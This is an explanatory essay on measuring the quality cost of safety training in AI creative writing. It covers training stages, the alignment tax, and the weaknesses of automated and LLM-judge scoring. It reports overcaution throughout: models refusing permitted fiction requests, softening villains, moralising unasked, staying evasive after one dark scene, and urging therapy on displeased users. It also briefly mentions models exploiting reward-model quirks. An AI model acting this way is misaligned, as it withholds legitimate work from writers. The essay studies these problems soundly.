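# The quality cost of safety training in creative writing, measured by human evaluation

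## How models are trained for safety and used for writing

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further, mainly to follow instructions, but also to avoid producing harmful text, such as a recipe for a poison or abuse of an ethnic group. Training aimed at preventing harm is called safety training. Many writers and researchers believe that it makes the models' fiction, poetry and comedy worse. If they are right, safety training has a quality cost, meaning that on some set of requests the writing is worse than it would be if the model had received all its other training but no safety training. This is hard to check because safety training is mixed with a lot of training that has little to do with safety, and a finished story shows the combined effects.

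Suppose someone asks for a short story whose narrator poisons his brother to get the family farm and never regrets it. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may not treat this as a request. The sentence looks like an item from a list of writing exercises, so a likely continuation is another exercise. The model may also begin the story, perhaps a suitably nasty one, and then switch to something else halfway through. A trained assistant will nearly always address the request. It might write the story as asked, write one in which the narrator breaks down and confesses, or decline and offer a story about two brothers who make up.

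Those replies are invented, but a published example documents half of the contrast. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave two OpenAI models a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model, responded with three more story prompts. InstructGPT, the same kind of model after further training, wrote about a lost and exhausted frog that jumps into a time machine. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate their point but did not select among the outputs. InstructGPT was not trained to refuse requests, so safety training cannot explain why it wrote a story and GPT-3 did not. The poisoner's confession is harder to explain, because it could have come from safety training or from raters who simply like a tidy ending.

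### The stages of training

All training after the base model is called post-training, and the recipes published in 2022 still show its parts most clearly. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 requests at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning includes safety training when the example answer to a harmful request is a polite refusal.

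A model can also write the example answers used in training. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait it into saying something harmful. They then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its answer, and to rewrite the answer without it. They repeated this several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution", and fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In their worked example, advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi becomes a warning about privacy and the law. Applied to the poisoner's monologue, the same instruction to remove everything unethical would remove most of the story. It would take experiments to tell whether this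 training also affects fiction, since baiting an assistant is rather different from asking it for a story.

Next comes preference optimisation, which trains the model towards the outputs that people like better. In the version known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had a contractor rank between four and nine answers to the same request, broke each ranking into pairs, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the winner of each pair. For a request x, a preferred answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, training minimises

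loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the score that the reward model gives and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Only the result of the comparison enters the formula, and the rater's reason drops out. If a rater picks the milder of two stories, the reward model receives the same signal whether the milder story was better written or merely less upsetting.

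One way to keep such reasons apart is to ask separate questions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in an earlier Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the training then treated as the worse one. The two sets of judgments conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on a mixture could learn both.

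In the reinforcement learning stage the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards what scores well. The reward in InstructGPT had a brake built in:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from where it started, and β sets how strongly. Without some such brake a model can run towards whatever quirks happen to please the reward model. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a later method, trains on the comparisons directly and needs no separate reward model.)

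If harmlessness comparisons helped train the reward model, its scores at this stage reward the assistant for avoiding harm as well as for being useful. The constitutional method uses its written principles again here. A model compares two answers to a harmful prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons on harmlessness, but people still supply the comparisons on helpfulness. The first list had around ten principles, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

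Crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Bai and colleagues reported in the Constitutional AI paper that after an objectionable message, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. If someone was drafting a long story in one sitting, a single grim scene might therefore make the assistant evasive in later chapters. The researchers tried to fix this by training the assistant to explain its objections and telling raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This made refusals more informative, but it did not necessarily make stories better.

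### Filters and hidden instructions

Many safety measures sit outside the model, so a refusal may come from a separate program that checks requests on the way in or replies on the way out and blocks what looks dangerous. The filter doesn't change the model, and a developer can switch it off without retraining. In their earlier project, Bai and colleagues tried a filter that flagged requests unlike the ordinary ones in their helpfulness data. It rejected most strange and harmful requests after training on few or no harmful examples. Such a detector seems poorly suited to fiction, since good writing prompts are often strange.

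Instructions placed before the conversation can also change the output. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave a base model 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in total, as a prompt. The assistant in them was polite, helpful and accurate, and never refused a dangerous request, but the model still often avoided harmful behaviour. A commercial chat service may combine training, hidden instructions and filters, so a tester can learn little from a dull story on its website about which of them affected the writing.

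Even a base model may have been shaped by safety work, because developers can remove toxic documents from its training text. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which this made the model's output less harmful but its predictions slightly worse. This step is separate from post-training and from filters applied to the finished model.

### Writing tasks and human judges

Stories, poems, jokes and free conversation are forms of open-ended generation, tasks with many different good answers and no answer key. In human evaluation, people read the outputs and either score each one (InstructGPT's raters used a scale from 1 to 7) or make pairwise comparisons, picking the better of two texts on a stated criterion. The result of many comparisons is usually a win rate, the share of pairs in which raters preferred one model's text.

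Writing was a large part of what people wanted from these models early on. Of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent to its test interface, Ouyang and colleagues classed 45.6% as generation and 11.2% as brainstorming. Classification and question answering, the tasks most common in automatic tests, made up only about 18%. "Generation" covers far more than fiction, but one of the paper's example requests is for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

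For the final evaluation, the raters' instructions listed sexual or violent content as harmful if the user had not asked for it, so they allowed for a murder scene that the user had requested. In borderline cases, however, raters had to imagine which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That test is sensible for an email, but it might count against a story about an unrepentant poisoner. Two of the contractors who supplied the training data gave the same verdict only about 73% of the time, across requests of all kinds.

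### The alignment tax

The term "alignment tax" describes the worry that making a model behave safely will make it perform worse. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry lists its earliest known use as an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A reading list on the EA Forum includes a 2017 article by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. The term originally had a broad meaning and did not begin with language model assistants. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance, and describes a range from "No Tax" to a "Max Tax" that leaves an aligned system with no performance at all.

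Askell and colleagues applied the term to language models in 2021. They defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, which covers much more than safety. They compared models with and without the sample conversations described above, and also tested models trained to reproduce the effect of those conversations. The conversations made small models worse at programming problems and the two largest models better. Models of every size did slightly worse at supplying the missing last word of a passage. Askell and colleagues did not train models to refuse requests or test creative writing, and they warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

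The first well-known measurement came a few months later with InstructGPT. Raters preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, the base model it was trained from, on several standard benchmarks. The scores below are for the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

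| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

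Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage (last column) recovered much of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. Most of the loss on DROP occurred during supervised fine-tuning and persisted afterward.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because it compared a base model with one that had gone through all of post-training. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness, and they let the model carry out harmful requests. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, the largest InstructGPT produced text that scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The training that lowered the reading scores was mostly training in following instructions. Those scores also don't measure fiction writing,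 since a model can get worse at arithmetic in a paragraph about census figures and still write the same story as before. The preference result is more relevant because people judged responses to real requests, many of them for writing, but it is a single average over everything from summaries to stories.

### The claim that training improves the model

Anthropic's researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in April 2022. Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no". The training severely reduced their small models' performance. But at 13 and 52 billion parameters, the models trained to be helpful and harmless beat their base versions on benchmarks when given no worked examples and matched them when given some, which the researchers called an alignment bonus. Because this comparison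 tested helpfulness and harmlessness training together, on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, a gain from better instruction-following could have hidden a loss from harmlessness training.

In the same project, professional writers composed example conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about creative writing, because the writers were playing a helpful assistant, not writing fiction. The researchers also advised caution in interpreting the result.

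*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay addressed to alignment researchers, used RLHF as its main example of a technique that makes a model both safer and more capable. Its best evidence was that the leading laboratories had all adopted RLHF, including some that, in the essay's view, probably cared little about alignment, because a model without it could not compete. The essay also said that GPT-4 was far more useful than its own base model. This is a persuasive explanation of why companies use RLHF, especially to anyone who has tried to get a usable story out of a raw base model.

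A reader commenting on the essay argued that RLHF improves performance as people judge it because they reward helpful answers as well as harmless ones. If raters were told to reward only helpfulness, the commenter said, the model's abilities would probably not suffer and might well improve, and refusals were already a common complaint about what these systems could do. A reply defending the essay said that the gap between GPT-4 and its base model went far beyond refusals or naughty words. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model can gain a great deal from post-training as a whole and still lose a little from the safety part. Testing for that loss requires two models that differ only in their safety training.

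In 2022, Anthropic trained models close to this description, some on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its crowdworkers compared the models on how well they helped with text tasks of any kind, and a short story had no more weight than an edited document or a chat about someone's plans.

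## What counts as a quality cost

Suppose two models differ only in that the second has had safety training. Give both the same writing requests and let the same people judge the results. The quality cost is the difference between the average scores:

cost = mean quality without safety training − mean quality with it

If readers give the first model's stories 6.0 on average and the second model's 5.8, the cost is 0.2.

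That number holds only for one set of requests and one group of raters. The same pair of models might show no cost on birthday limericks and a large one on war novels, and poets might disagree with people who rarely read poems. The question raters answer matters as much. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had online raters compare four-line poems from a base model and two assistants built on it. The base model won every comparison on originality and none on pleasantness. This result reflects post-training as a whole, not safety training alone, but it shows how the same training can look like a loss on one criterion and a gain on another.

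The quality cost can also be negative, meaning that safety training improved the writing. A model without it might put a slur or graphic violence into a bedtime story, and parents would rate the story lower. Safety data can also include examples of requests that the model should not refuse. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, includes harmless requests that resemble ones the model should decline. Its developers found that these helped to prevent needless refusals.

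Some published definitions make little allowance for gains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" bring, which assumes a loss before any measurement. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models trained to reason step by step, calculates both gains and losses but counts only losses as a tax. If a dozen studies recorded their losses in full and their gains as zero, the average would show a tax even if the scores had changed only by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that research on the tax measures several distinct things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

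### The argument from base models

The case against safety training often runs like this:

1. Trained assistants write worse than base models.
2. Their training includes safety training.
3. So safety training makes their writing worse.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the assistant was also trained to follow instructions and to please raters, and either kind of training could have made the writing worse.

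One of the assistants in West and Potts's poetry contests came from the Tulu 3 recipe, so it is possible to look up what else it learned. Supervised fine-tuning used 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983, or about 12%, dealt with safety and other requests that call for something short of compliance. About half dealt with mathematics or programming. Anyone who blames the 12% for a dull poem about coffee needs a reason to acquit the algebra. (The share of prompts is a poor guide to influence, since a little data can change a model's manner a great deal.)

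Raters' taste is a more likely cause than algebra. West and Potts asked people which poems they preferred, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Preference optimisation on such judgments would push poems towards pleasantness even if no rater had thought about harm.

The same confusion can enter through a formula. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

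Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model after its initial training on text, and θ_safe is the model after one or more stages of post-training. If those stages teach anything besides safety, the formula charges safety for all of it. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses the term for everything that RLHF costs, including the part that makes a model helpful. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a reader who takes "alignment" to mean "safety" will misread the result.

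Safety training can have a quality cost even when the finished assistant outscores the base model. Suppose a base model's stories score 4.0, instruction training raises the score to 6.5, and safety training lowers it to 6.2. The finished assistant scores 2.2 points higher than the base model, but the quality cost is still 0.3 points.

The case that safety training lowers quality would be stronger if the losses were concentrated in the behavior it targets. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked assistants to play fictional characters and used LLM judges to score how faithfully they did it. Villains averaged 2.62 and moral paragons 3.21, and the models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation. Safety training explains that pattern better than algebra does. But villains may be harder for any model to play. They made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection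 of scenes behind the test, so models may have had less practice with them. Without a comparison to a model that has had no safety training, we can't tell how much of the gap safety training caused.

### What each comparison isolates

The table begins with the comparison that isolates safety training least. The filter comes last because it involves no training at all.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
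|---|---|---|
| Base model against finished assistant | All of post-training, and usually the form of the prompt | The combined effect of everything the assistant learned |
| Successive checkpoints of one model | One stage of training | The effect of that stage, which may mix safety with other lessons |
| Same recipe with and without safety data | The safety examples | The effect of those examples |
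| Model trained only to be helpful against one also trained to be harmless | The harmlessness judgments, and the balance between the two aims | The effect of harmlessness training at that balance |
| Filter on against filter off | A program outside the model | The cost of the filter, and nothing about training |

Comparing a model's checkpoints can help narrow down which part of training changed its writing, but it doesn't isolate the cause. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of one model continue human-written short stories. By automated measures, the continuations grew more uniform as post-training went on, but the researchers state that their design can't identify which data or rewards were responsible. The first comparison also changes both the training and the prompt, because the base model received only the opening of a story, while the later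 checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it.

The same kind of training can reduce a model's variety by very different amounts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three kinds of training with different data. One lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards, while the other lost a substantial part during preference optimisation.

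A checkpoint comparison is far more useful when one stage contains only safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models that were trained to reason and then put through a separate safety stage, which lowered their reasoning scores. Scores fell further after training on flat refusals than after training on another safety dataset. But part of the loss could come from extra training on unfamiliar text, whatever its subject. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation, since training on refined versions of the safety examples preserved reasoning ability and left the models about as safe, or safer. Both papers tested reasoning rather than fiction. A useful control for a study of stories would be a third model that gets the same amount of extra training on text unrelated to safety.

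Leaving the safety data out of a mixed recipe avoids the problem of a separate stage. Tulu 3 tests this in supervised fine-tuning of its smaller model, whose score on an automated test of chat replies stayed at 12.4 without the safety data. But many of the remaining training answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had themselves been through safety training. A model that imitates them may pick up some of their caution even without safety examples. "All else equal" is also hard to satisfy exactly, because removing the safety examples leaves the model with less training, and replacing them teaches it something else.

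Comparing Anthropic's 2022 helpful-only models with those also trained to be harmless has a similar flaw. Bai and colleagues started both kinds from a model that already imitated the polite assistant in the sample conversations, so the helpful-only models were not entirely free of harmlessness training. The result also depends on how training balances helpfulness and harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many of the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed this on optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A fiction test before that change might well have found a larger loss of quality than one after it, though both would have been testing the effect of safety training.

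Neither of these designs is clearly better, and both are much better than a comparison with a base model. Switching a filter on and off gives the cleanest experiment, but a filter that only blocks text can cause refusals and not the other kinds of damage to a story, such as a villain who is changed to repent.

### Four kinds of loss

In the earlier example, an unrepentant narrator poisons his brother for the farm. In a refusal, the model offers a gentler story about two brothers instead. In a softened version, the narrator loses his nerve and halves the dose, so the brother only falls ill. A moralising version keeps the murder but adds a paragraph about how land gained by blood yields a bitter harvest.

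Softening doesn't always make a character gentler. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, and a poisoner who shouts is a weaker villain than one who asks kindly about his brother's cough. Softening can also be hard to tell from moralising, as when the narrator confesses on the last page. A workable rule is to call it moralising if deleting the passage leaves the story the user asked for, and softening if the plot has been moving towards remorse since the first scene.

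Moralising is the hardest of the three to attribute to safety training. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, held 24 writing sessions with one of Google's Gemini models and judged the output themselves. They found softening, which they call "tone policing", in five sessions and moralising in six. Five of the six moralising sessions were on harmless subjects such as making breakfast, and only one was on a dark subject such as a serial killer. They describe such habits as frequent by-products of safety training, but they did not test a model without that training, and the model could also have learned to moralise from raters who like uplifting endings.

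*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores replies to harmless requests using separate yes-or-no questions about explicit refusals, unrequested moralising and watered-down answers, then combines the results into a single score. A study of fiction should count these faults separately, because a writer can delete a moralising passage in seconds but may have to rewrite a softened plot.

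Homogenisation appears only across many outputs. A hundred people might ask for the poisoner story and get a hundred competent stories, eighty of which have the poison going into tea on a rainy day. Each reader sees only one story and has no complaint, so the average score doesn't change and the formula at the start of this section would show no quality cost. Homogenisation therefore has to be measured separately, as variety without safety training minus variety with it.

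Variety and average quality can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that an LLM judge preferred the post-trained models to the base model over 97% of the time, while variety fell by about 63%. These results reflect post-training as a whole, not safety training alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data, so low variety is not in itself a sign of safety training.

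### A worked case

Suppose a model receives 1,000 writing requests, of which 50 involve dark material. Without safety training, it scores 6.0 on every request. After safety training, it refuses 10 of the 50, and these refusals count as zero. It softens the other 40, and their scores fall to 5.0. Scores on the remaining 950 requests stay the same.

| Requests | Number | Score without safety training | Score with it | Points lost in total |
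|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, model refuses | 10 | 6.0 | 0 | 60 |
| Dark, model softens | 40 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| All others | 950 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The model has lost 100 points over 1,000 requests, an average of 0.1 points per request. On the 50 dark requests, the average loss is 2.0 points. A company could fairly call the loss negligible across all its traffic, even though a crime novelist using the same model could reasonably find it severe.

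If the researchers drop refusals from the data, perhaps because a refusal contains no story to judge, a model can improve its result by refusing more. In this example, the loss shrinks to 40 points over 990 requests, an average of 0.04, and the average loss on dark requests halves to 1.0. If the model had refused all 50 dark requests, only the 950 unchanged ones would remain and the measured loss would be zero.

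Base models can benefit from the same kind of omission. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model on each topic, so failed attempts didn't count against any model. That makes sense for comparing finished poems, but it hides how often a user would have to try again.

The example also assumes that safety training doesn't affect the quality of responses to the 950 ordinary requests. If a slight tendency to moralise lowered each of their scores by 0.1, a difference few readers would notice in any one story, the total loss would rise by 95 points and the average loss would nearly double, to 0.195.

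### Whether a refusal should score zero

The argument for scoring a refusal as zero is that the user asked for a story and didn't get one. But on a scale from 1 to 7, like the one InstructGPT's raters used, a zero puts even a polite refusal below the worst possible story. The zero was assigned by the researchers rather than the raters, and it accounts for 60 of the 100 points lost in the worked case.

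If a refusal scores r instead, the quality cost in the example is 0.1 − 0.01r on average and 2 − 0.2r on dark requests. With r = 1, the lowest mark on the scale, these are 0.09 and 1.8. With r = 3, on the grounds that a clear explanation has some value, they are 0.07 and 1.4.

Some writers might defend giving a refusal more than the minimum mark. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), 22 creative writers responded to refusals of innocuous requests of the kind they usually make. Whether a refusal encouraged useful reflection depended on the stage of the work, the writer's beliefs about good writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. This is a reason to ask writers how they value refusals, but it is little evidence of how a novelist would value a refusal to write her murder scene. A refusal is also honest, in that the novelist knows at once that she needs another tool, whereas a softened draft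 may mislead her into thinking it is the best the model can write.

The safest approach is to report how often each model refused, how good its finished pieces were, and a combined score calculated twice, once counting refusals as zero and once giving them the lowest rating on the scale. If the two combined scores lead to different conclusions, the result depends more on the score the researchers chose for refusals than on the writing.

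Some refusals are right, for instance when a "story" is only a pretext for getting working instructions for a nerve agent. The refusal still counts toward the quality cost because the user received no story, but it is justified. Researchers who would rather exclude these requests should do so before they see any replies, or they may end up excusing whatever the model happened to refuse.

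## Why automated scores fail on stories and poems

The formula for the quality cost uses an average score for each model. Paying people to read thousands of stories is slow and expensive, so researchers often score the stories with a program. This works best when a task has an answer key, which open-ended writing lacks.

### Overlap with a reference text

The oldest scores compare a model's output with a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, looks at runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words:

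BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also appear in the reference text, p₂ is the same share for two-word runs, and so on. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, designed for summaries, usually divides by the number of word runs in the reference, not in the output. ROUGE-2, for example, is the share of the reference's two-word runs that appear in the output.

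Suppose the reference for the poisoner story opens with "My brother drank the tea and thanked me for it." Two models offer other openings.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By harvest the farm was mine, and nobody had asked about the well. | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| My brother left the tea and thanked me for it. | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The first output is a perfectly good opening, but it shares only "the" and "and" with the reference. The second changes one word, and the brother lives. A softened copy therefore gets high marks while a good story with a different murder in it gets almost none. (Some versions of BLEU avoid a flat zero when no longer run matches, but the order of the two outputs would stay the same.)

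Both scores depend on good answers using much the same words, which is roughly true of translated sentences but not of fiction. In *LitBench*, a test of automated judges of fiction, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) call BLEU and ROUGE poorly suited to open-ended generation. Their preprint (2025) quotes a 2018 paper that called such scores "not useful" for story generation.

### Model probability

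Perplexity needs no reference text. It measures how well a language model predicts a passage:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments), and p is the probability the model assigned to each one, given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/12, the perplexity would be 12, as if the model were choosing among 12 equally likely words at each step. Predictable text has low perplexity, so anyone who uses a low score as a sign of quality assumes that good writing is predictable.

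Text with very low perplexity can be bad writing. In the experiments of *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), human-written text had a perplexity of 12.38, and model text that scored lower tended to lack variety and repeat itself. Sampling freely from the model's probabilities caused the opposite problem, because unlikely words accumulated and made the context steadily stranger. The paper argues that generated text should come close to the perplexity of human text rather than go as low as possible. This target rules out loops and gibberish, but dull prose could meet it too, so meeting it doesn't show that a story or poem is good.

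The way a developer samples from a model also affects the score. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) notes that searching for the most probable text suits translation and question answering, where the task heavily constrains the answer, while creative tasks may benefit from randomness. In nucleus sampling, a common compromise, the model chooses each next word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold admits less likely words, which can change perplexity without any change in training.

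Perplexity comparisons between models with and without safety training also depend on which model calculates the probabilities. A base model will tend to assign lower perplexity to its own kind of prose than to an assistant's. If each model scores its own stories, training that concentrates probability on a few safe continuations will lower perplexity and make the blander model look better. Perplexity can show that two sets of stories differ, but not which is worse.

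### Counts of variety

Two common scores measure variety instead of quality. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word runs divided by the total number of runs. "The tea was cold. The tea was bitter." contains eight words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 5/8. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the outputs in a set, with each output scored against all the others as references. A low Self-BLEU means the outputs share few phrases.

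A program that picked words at random from a dictionary would score very well on both diversity measures. This favours base models, because wandering off the story adds variety. If distinct-n falls after post-training, the model may have become more repetitive, or it may be making fewer mistakes. Longer stories also tend to have lower distinct-n because they reuse words like "the" and "and" more often. Refusals can distort the count too, since ten identical apologies share every phrase, and a tester who leaves them in will record refusal as homogenisation.

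These counts can also miss homogenisation. Eighty stories about the same poisoned tea would have a high distinct-n if each used fresh wording. Detecting this similarity requires measures of plot and structure.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads a story and scores it, or reads two and picks the better one. In principle, it can reward a good story unlike any reference text, which no word count can do. Much of the confidence in such judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Those people were 58 experts and thousands of users of a chatbot comparison website. They judged replies from chat assistants, where a judge can often check whether the reply answers the question.

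LitBench tests automated judges on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote on them. Each of the 2,480 pairs in the test set contains two stories written for the same prompt and posted from 2023 onwards, and a judge is correct when it picks the one with more votes. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts were close. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that it had not won by being visible for more time. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result.

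Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and two small open models reached 58% and 60%. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the forum, and the best of these reached 78%. Asking a trained judge to reason in writing before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges might do better. Nobody knows how close to 100% any judge could get, because votes also reflect jokes, timing and an author's reputation.

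The test stories were written by people, whereas a study of safety training has to judge stories written by models. Fein and colleagues also tested model-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, a trained reward model picked the best and worst of each batch, and 46 crowdworkers compared the two. The crowdworkers preferred the story the reward model had scored higher 56.4% of the time, a small margin for the best against the worst of 64. According to the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. The researchers also ran their best reward model on five outside tests of writing quality, which consist largely of edited or model-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

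A weak judge can still be useful if its error rate is the same for both models. Suppose people prefer model A's story in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks the story people prefer 73% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge will then pick model A's story in 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or 54.6%, of pairs. Model A still leads, but by less, and testing more stories will make that lead easier to detect.

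### Agreement on structure, disagreement on originality

LLM judges may also agree with people about one quality of a story but not another. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on the same 160 story tasks, giving the instructions either all at once or over five to nine turns. When the instructions were spread out, a story might be well under way before the model received the instructions for its ending. All six models were already trained as assistants, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of safety training or of post-training as a whole. It is relevant here because LLM judges and people scored some of the same stories.

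The judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, scored all 960 pairs from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Three volunteers scored 50 of the pairs on the same scale. A positive difference below means that stories written with all the instructions given at the start scored higher. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the volunteers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

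| Criterion | Difference, LLM judges | Difference, people | 95% interval, people | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | +0.476 | +0.527 | 0.313 to 0.740 | 0.201 |
| Craft | +0.248 | +0.460 | 0.240 to 0.673 | 0.232 |
| Genre effectiveness | +0.225 | +0.347 | 0.080 to 0.607 | 0.213 |
| Characterisation | +0.054 | +0.193 | −0.013 to 0.397 | 0.077 |
| Originality | −0.078 | +0.187 | −0.007 to 0.380 | 0.036 |

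Automated and human scores agree closely on structure. The automated scores also suggest that gradual instructions make stories slightly more original, while the human scores lean the other way. But the interval for the human scores just includes zero, the automated figure comes from many more pairs, and the volunteers barely agreed with one another about what was original. The disagreement is a reason to distrust automated originality scores, though it falls well short of proof that people would reverse them. Individual stories showed a similar pattern, with a correlation between automated and human scores of 0.63 on structure and 0.44 on originality.

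Singh and colleagues also asked an LLM judge to pick the better story in 30 pairs, with one person judging each pair. The judge and the person agreed 63% of the time on which story followed the instructions better, but only 40% of the time on which was better written. Both could call a tie, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but agreement adjusted for chance was only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge was still fairly consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two stories, it kept its verdict on writing quality in 83% of pairs and on following instructions in 77%. It was most consistent on the question where it agreed with people least, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

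### A bias shared by judge and judged

Most LLM judges are themselves finished assistants, and their makers have usually put them through safety training. If that training has given them a taste for cautious text, they will favour the very model whose losses they are supposed to measure. Write a judge's score as the quality people would see plus some bias:

measured cost = true cost + (mean bias without safety training − mean bias with it)

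A judge that adds half a point only to softened stories distorts the measured cost, whereas one that adds half a point to every story does not, because it raises both models' averages equally. The earlier pair of models had average ratings of 6.0 and 5.8, so the true cost was 0.2. If safety training softens half the second model's stories, the judge will raise that model's average by 0.25, to 6.05. The measured cost is then −0.05, and safety training appears to have improved the writing. Scoring more stories would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

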